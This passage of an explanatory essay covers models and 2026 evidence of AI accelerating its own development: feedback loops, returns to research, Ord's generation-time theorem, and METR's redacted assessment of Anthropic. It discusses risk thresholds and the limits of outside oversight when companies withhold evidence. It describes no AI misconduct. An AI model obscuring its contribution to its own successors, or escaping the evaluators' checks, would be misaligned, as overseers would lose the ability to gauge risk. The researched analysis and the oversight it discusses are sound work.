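For the sixth test, Nordhaus reasoned that if the statistics missed improvements in computers, the industries that use computers should seem to become more productive for no visible reason. He found no broad sign of this.

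Even the positive results put a singularity far in the future. In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20 per cent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when about 80 per cent of income goes to capital. If capital's share followed its trend since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

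Nordhaus called these projections primitive. Because they extend past trends, they can't predict an acceleration, which is what he was testing for. The first test has a similar problem, since the elasticity could jump if machines became able to do nearly every job, and past estimates would then be a poor guide. The tests are better evidence that no singularity had begun than that none was near.

The Stanford lab's newer ratings reflect how unusual today's figures would be if each trend had gone flat after 2010. A measure can therefore be rated "strong" just for continuing an old trend, as both measures with that rating have done. Capital's share of income was rising long before modern AI, and Nordhaus noted that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise. Growth in output and productivity, where an economic singularity would have to appear, shows no break from the past.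 The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation so far.

### The case for explosive growth and the objections

Tom Davidson set out the case for much faster growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double the economy about every two years and eight months. He accepted that income per person in the leading economies had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

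Davidson's main argument builds on Kremer. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when people grew richer and began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do people's work, including research, a growing economy could build more of them, and the loop would start again. He added that the growth rate has risen greatly over the past 10,000 years, so even someone who trusts none of the models should allow some chance that it will rise again.

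In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

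The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these results are sensitive to small changes in the returns to capital. It argues that once AI removes the need for workers, growth eventually slows if doubling the capital stock slightly less than doubles output, but accelerates without limit if it slightly more than doubles output.

This is a good reason to doubt that growth would become infinite, but a weaker reason to doubt the claim about 30 per cent growth. Suppose a one per cent rise in capital raises output by only 0.95 per cent, investment stays at the same share of output, and machines never wear out. If the capital stock starts out growing by 30 per cent a year, it will still be growing by about 21 per cent a year after it has grown a thousandfold. Returns would have to be well below this level to prevent explosive growth, and they could be if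 land, energy or some human task remained scarce.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made a different objection in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. He argued that the inventions of the century after 1870 brought changes that could happen only once. Homes got running water and electric light, and travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet, but airliners have not become faster since the late 1950s. He estimated that better technology and organization raised American output by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, and by about a third of that afterwards. Computers brought a brief revival around the turn of the century, but it was over by 2004.

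Gordon's history is strong evidence against expecting faster growth just because computers keep improving, since they improved enormously while growth slowed. It is weaker evidence against the scenario Davidson describes, because people still did almost all the research and most of the other work throughout the period Gordon studied.

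## 2025 to 2026: Models of AI systems improving their successors

In 2025 and 2026, several groups adapted the economists' equations to a case Gordon's history does not cover, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. They asked whether progress would then keep speeding up or soon slow down again.

### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could help produce better AI. In the software loop, AI systems improve the training methods, data and code used to build their successors. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips, taking over work that engineers now do at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots make more chips, which includes building the factories and mining the raw materials.

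These loops run at different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and smaller improvements to a finished model take much less time. Chip factories have to adopt better technology and then need many months to produce a large stock of the new chips. Building a new factory takes years. Software research also needs no physical work, and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own researchers do it, so they could probably automate it first.

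The software loop is the fastest of the three but the most likely to fade, because doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of ideas they find. Robots can build about twice as many factories when their number doubles, as long as raw materials hold out. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50 per cent with the software loop alone, 75 per cent with chip technology added, and 90 per cent with all three. These odds are very rough and leave out regulation and war. If the software loop did fade, an explosion might start no faster than the AI progress of the early 2020s and speed up only as robots built more factories.

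### When more researchers outrun harder problems

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the software loop with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed number of computers and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows.

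If the second and third doublings instead require only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, which differ only in whether each doubling requires more or less than twice as much work as the one before.

The general version starts from Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that one unit of computing power can do, and let C be the computing power available. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is

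L = CA

Replacing L with CA turns L^λ into C^λ A^λ, and the two powers of A combine:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this is again the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. Better software increases the research workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential when the first effect is stronger, which means λ is greater than β. Solomonoff's 1985 model relied on much the same step.

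A small difference between λ and β eventually has large effects. The table shows A when it starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Years | Exponent 0.9 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

With an exponent of 1.1, the first doubling takes about eight months and each later one takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, so A reaches infinity after ten years. With an exponent of 0.9, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before, but A still rises a thousandfold in ten years, so a process that fades by this definition could still change the world.

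Automating AI research would first create a very large workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about half a million tokens on a task that takes a person up to a working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, within the paper's range of 2 million to 200 million.

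That estimate assumes an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

### Estimating the returns to software research

Most papers report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research. In the model, if the number of researchers in a field grows at a steady rate, the field's software improves at λ/β times that rate. For example, if the number of researchers grows by 10 per cent a year and software efficiency by 14 per cent, the ratio is 1.4. If the ratio is above 1, progress would accelerate after full automation.

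Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made such estimates in 2024, measuring effort by the number of researchers in each field. Eth and Davidson report that the central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for programs that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem.

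Eth and Davidson raised these figures to between 1 and 4 to allow for kinds of progress that the data leave out, such as new abilities. They then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would no longer be growing. Both adjustments are guesses, and either could move the estimate across the threshold of 1.

A later study by Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) has the same problem. They estimated the returns in three areas of AI research, with central figures between 1.2 and 1.9. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90 per cent ranges were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third rules out returns below 1, which would mean a slowdown. A summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describes the existing data as weak and the evidence for high returns as suggestive but highly uncertain. Ho and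 Whitfill recommended targeted experiments.

The historical estimates could be too high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from that growth. Some inventions are useful only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. The estimates could also be too low because they treat better AI systems as if they were merely more numerous, and many mediocre researchers may not be able to do the work of one genius.

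Chan and colleagues also calculated how fast progress might become. They averaged the estimates of Ho and Whitfill to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that software efficiency now doubles every four and a half months. On these assumptions, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. The ratio between λ and β can be used to tell whether progress would accelerate, but not how soon. If both were half as large, their ratio would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

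Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a more direct guess in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They thought such an explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress. The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few people wrote most of them. Davidson and Daniel Eth also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Ho worked on both sets of historical estimates.

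### Experiments need computing power too

The equation L = CA includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, but they would also need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of experiments stayed fixed, a million more researchers might help as little as faster designers helped the bridge-building firm that was short of inspectors.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether research labour can replace computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two were probably good substitutes.

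On this reading, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, far above the threshold of 1, so an explosion would need only the earlier condition that λ is greater than β.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models. Those models had grown so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing power got cheaper. Yet the companies kept spending a larger share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not do without it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

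In that case, a software explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. So the same small dataset can support an explosion or nearly rule it out, depending on what counts as an experiment.

The data are also poor. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every company and year. The fixed fraction is a particular problem for the second version because it implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this version's estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

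Eth and Davidson give reasons to think that limited computing power may not hold research back. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing research could also find bugs before an experiment starts, choose their experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

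That last point fails if the experiments must keep up with the latest models, because the saved computing power would go into making those models more capable. Learning from experiments a thousand times smaller isn't enough either if the factor stays at a thousand, because researchers would get a one-time increase in experiments, while an explosion needs the supply to keep growing. AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, and nobody has shown how far they could improve at this.

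Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present pace of progress. AI systems can generate their own training material, but models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models tend to get worse. Zhang and colleagues discuss this problem, known as model collapse. The danger is smaller in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer before a model is trained on it.

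More and better chips would relieve the shortage of experiments. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek included hardware in their 2026 paper "When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?", which treats technologies as a network in which each can speed up research on the others. Chan and colleagues report that the four found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But the software loop would then depend partly on the slower chip loops.

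Cunningham and colleagues build on that network and give a simple rule for whether software progress accelerates when people, computing power and data stay fixed. They multiply the elasticities of the links around each loop, then add the results for all the loops. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. For example, a one per cent improvement in software might directly speed up further improvement by 0.4 per cent. It might also make AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, with each one per cent of capability speeding up software research by 0.8 per cent. The second loop then adds 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The total is 0.8, so growth slows down.

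If the last link strengthened from 0.8 to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. If a shortage of experiments cut that link to zero, the total would fall to 0.4. The paper's rough calibration of September 2026 puts today's loops below the threshold.

### Ord's theorem about generation time

All the equations so far assume that each improvement immediately starts helping with the next one. In August 2026 Ord examined what happens without that assumption. An AI company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

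A finite-time singularity is impossible if the generation time is fixed, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. For example, suppose A starts at 1 and each yearly round adds A². Over five years, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and it remains finite at every later date. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the yearly version has only reached 2.

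The same is true if generation times vary but never fall below some minimum, even a minute. For a singularity they have to approach zero, and quickly enough. Ord's theorem states that A goes to infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity, so A eventually passes every finite level.

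In one of Ord's examples, the Zeno condition fails. Successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth generation, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the sum of the generation times grows without limit.

A can stay bounded even through infinitely many rounds of improvement. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on, infinitely many finish within two years. If the gains in A follow the same sequence, A never rises by more than 2.

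A singularity requires both conditions, but the gains can be tiny even when both hold. Ord describes a process in which the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. It has a singularity after about 100 years, but A gains only about 69 in the first 50. The earlier process, which has no singularity, produced a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The theorem shows which processes reach infinity, but this can be a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

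Growth can therefore be faster than any exponential without producing a singularity, as in the sequence that passed three million in five rounds. This possibility was hard to see in most earlier models. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity, so a forecaster who saw growth rates rising might conclude that a singularity was coming. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent, 20 per cent and then 30 per cent in successive months. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity.

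Ord also warns against using doubling times to look for a singularity. If each generation takes a fixed time, ever larger gains per generation can push the doubling time towards zero without a singularity.

Eth and Davidson had already argued that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for instance, a two-month training run could take a third as long and still produce a model with ten times as much effective training. They wrote that if each run were somewhat faster than the last, training time could eventually approach zero.

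Ord's theorem shows that producing each generation of AI somewhat faster than the last is not enough for a singularity. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep falling, but too slowly to produce one. Ord also thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements, such as changes to the software around a finished model, take only seconds, but they affect a small part of the process and would probably run out if nothing else improved. Better training methods take months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

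The theorem does not refute the forecasts of very fast progress, since almost nobody expected a real quantity to become infinite, but it does change how one should expect the acceleration to end. In Ord's sketch, AI progress is exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. Growth speeds up as AI systems shorten the generation time. When that time can't fall any further, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential, as long as each round still improves A by the same percentage. Later, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

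### What the curve measures and where it stops

In the software models, A stands for efficiency, so an explosion in A means the same computers can do more and more work of a given quality. Ord therefore calls it an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says no one has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to separate efficiency from capability. In its model, greater efficiency lets the same computers do more research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction matters because plenty of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute over that bottleneck.

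Researchers also have to choose a scale for intelligence. The same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, as with chess ratings. A singularity is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm.

But some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but its reliability only rises to 100 per cent. Ord thinks much the same could happen with the research organisation METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be poor at learning new skills or at original work.

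Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on the curve's whole future course. An elasticity above 1 today is some evidence that one is coming, but the elasticity could later fall, and a process with an elasticity below 1 could later take off. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training.

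He lists several ceilings that could stop an explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best possible program. Training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. An explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence, and explosions starting from different AI systems could stop at different levels.

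## 2026: Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

The models of a software explosion depend on quantities that outsiders could only guess at, above all how much AI systems were already speeding up the development of new ones. In 2026 researchers began to measure this speedup, first using public test results and figures that AI companies reported about themselves. In November an outside team published its examination of one company's internal data.

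### Task length and combined scores

AI models soon get nearly everything on a test right, so researchers have to write a harder one, and its scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks, from snippets of software work that take a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

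A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can rely on the model to complete five-hour tasks unsupervised.

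The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. In May 2026 METR estimated that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. People wanted to know whether progress was speeding up again, but the best-known measure no longer covered a wide enough range of task lengths.

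The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single score. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch AI can estimate how hard each test is and place all the models on one scale, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. On the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 a year that Epoch had measured since 2024. Judging by released models alone, progress was fast in 2026 but hardly faster than in 2025.

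An earlier acceleration, around 2024, probably had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of progress, including the ECI and the time horizon, had sped up relative to a straight line through the data since 2023. Two separate lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. People had found a better way to train AI, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again once this training used a sizeable share of the companies' computing power.

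A total can also grow at an increasing rate when none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster simply because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

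### What the companies report about themselves

Test scores measure how good AI models are, but not how much the models contribute to developing the next ones. Until late 2026, the public relied almost entirely on AI companies for information about that contribution.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The same month OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few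 days under human direction. OpenAI reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

All these figures can rise without research getting much faster. An engineer who ships eight times as much code may be shipping a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If an AI system leads a quarter of the work, the project's finish date may still depend on the other three quarters, which need a person.

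Companies also ask their employees how much faster AI makes them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic considers AI at least as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls this very unlikely.

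In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. An experiment METR ran in 2025 supports the last point. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at estimating how much they help.

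### The 15 per cent threshold

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. By their rule, the strengths of all the feedback loops must add up to more than 1. To apply it, they rearranged it as the product of three quantities that someone could in principle measure:

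- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort;
- how much more capable a model becomes when its algorithms improve.

For AI research to keep accelerating, each extra ECI point of AI capability has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. One estimate, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, put the increase at about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. On that estimate, AI was speeding up AI research, but not by enough to sustain an acceleration.

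The percentages compound, so the gap between the two rates widens as the index rises. At 9 per cent a point, research productivity doubles about every eight points, and at 15 per cent, about every five. If the index rises by 15 points in a year, the first rate multiplies productivity by about 3.6 and the second by about 8.

Cunningham and his co-authors call the calculation rough and write of "vast uncertainty" in both the data and the model. One source of uncertainty is how fast algorithms improve. Two of the estimates they list for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If the 15 per cent threshold was based on the lower figure, using the higher one and changing nothing else would reduce it to about 8 per cent, just below their estimate of 9 per cent. They also found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems for research.

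The 9 per cent figure is no more reliable, since it comes from the kind of self-report that METR's programmers got wrong. If engineers exaggerate, the true figure is even lower. But the paper also reports ample evidence that each point had recently begun to add more than before, so it does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### METR inside Anthropic

Much of the missing data existed only inside the companies, and in the summer Anthropic let METR look at some of it. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

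The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. They interviewed about 15 employees and met often with the two they believed knew most about measuring the speed-up. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

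METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

Several other numbers circulated in the press, partly because they answer different questions.

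| What the figure describes | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Scores on Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the test scores | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Calculation that includes other developers' models | 1.4 | |
| Anthropic's published figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which covers the statistical uncertainty in one calculation. The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement of how far off the whole conclusion might be. The next two rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and the last comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

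The figure of 1.4 deserves more attention than it got. METR itself warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. The 1.4 figure draws on several companies, so a slow start at one of them affects it less, and it gives less than half the acceleration of the estimate based on Anthropic alone.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these finished training between July and October. They matter because the public evidence had been thin. Anthropic's trend through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend,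 but the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was almost back on it. The unreleased models make it harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump, which one could still argue from the released models alone.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

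The 80 per cent figure has less evidence behind it than the doubling, which comes from test scores. Dividing the doubling among causes requires a judgement about what Anthropic would have achieved otherwise, and informal staff polls on the company's Slack don't help much. Employees put their productivity with the newest model at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR called these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. If employees had become 12 times as productive while the company progressed only twice as fast, something else must have been holding it back.

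Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people rather than by making complete contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. METR found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times with new information.

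### The redactions and the replies

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. It admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

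Readers might have disagreed even if they had seen the full text. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Most of METR's team, but not all, settled on a doubling. Some of the doubters' reasons may also be redacted.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Before reaching their conclusion, its staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress had depended on ever more computing power. That makes their conclusion somewhat more credible, but it can't replace evidence that others can check.

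Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying that explaining the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give other developers a "roadmap". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

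The roadmap argument is plausible, since a list of the methods that work best would help any competitor. But it would also justify hiding the evidence whenever AI really was speeding up research, which is when outsiders most need to see it. A separate arrangement, announced in October, restricts METR less. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly.

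In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and that the report had understated the acceleration overall. In a comment reproduced on the blog thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

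The blog's author had not expected the report to surprise so many people, because Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup six weeks earlier. Others took the report as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner.

### Why a doubling doesn't settle the question

Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year, and new AI tools raise that to 20. If the next models help researchers only slightly more than the present ones, while ideas keep getting harder to find, the pace may slip to 18 points and then 16. If each new model helps much more than the last, the pace may rise to 30 and then 50. Someone who measures only the first change will find a doubling in both cases. Cunningham and his co-authors tried to estimate how much the next improvement adds, which one needs to know to tell the two cases apart.

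METR's result doesn't replace their estimate, because it shows how quickly the index was rising, not how much each point added to research productivity. The Slack polls come closer to measuring that. If employees' productivity really doubled between two models, the gain would exceed the 15 per cent threshold only if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. This calculation is no more reliable than the polls.

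Anthropic's computing power was also still growing. METR showed that the growth of training compute had not sped up, but acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress keeps speeding up after compute stops growing. Nobody has tested this by holding compute constant, and no leading company is likely to do so.

An acceleration can also be temporary, and Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI research to produce such "growth spurts". Suppose AI reduces the resources needed for only some of the steps in training a model. Progress then looks impressive at first but stalls once the other steps use most of the resources, as inspections held back the bridge-building firm. The researchers expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with the basic design of a model, where checking an idea can require a great deal of resources.

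The same problem affects the measurements. Anthropic's index consists largely of tasks whose answers a computer can check. Progress on those tasks could double while progress on messier work stayed much the same, and METR listed this among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. It could also be underestimating it. METR noted that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

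### September's arguments after November

In September the technology writer Ramez Naam had argued, among other things, in his essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's models had made little progress on tasks taken from the company's real research. METR's report does not refute this, since it concerns another company and better-defined tasks. Models can progress quickly on tests but slowly on real research, and if both trends continue, the feedback loop will stay weak.

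Developments in November did weaken the broader argument that released models showed no acceleration. That argument was a fair reading of the public data in September. The data now seem to have lagged behind what the companies had internally, so a steady trend in public releases is poor evidence that research inside the companies isn't speeding up.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He may well be right, but the systems that METR studied also fell short of that standard and apparently still helped to double the pace of AI research.

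The same month, more than 20 researchers took a more alarmed view, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wrote that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The arithmetic is plausible, since three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, and a time horizon that grows tenfold a year would go from 16 hours to 500 in about 18 months. But at that horizon the model would still fail half the time, on tasks far tidier than a real research project, and METR could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

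## 1965 to 2026: Predicted dates and claims of arrival

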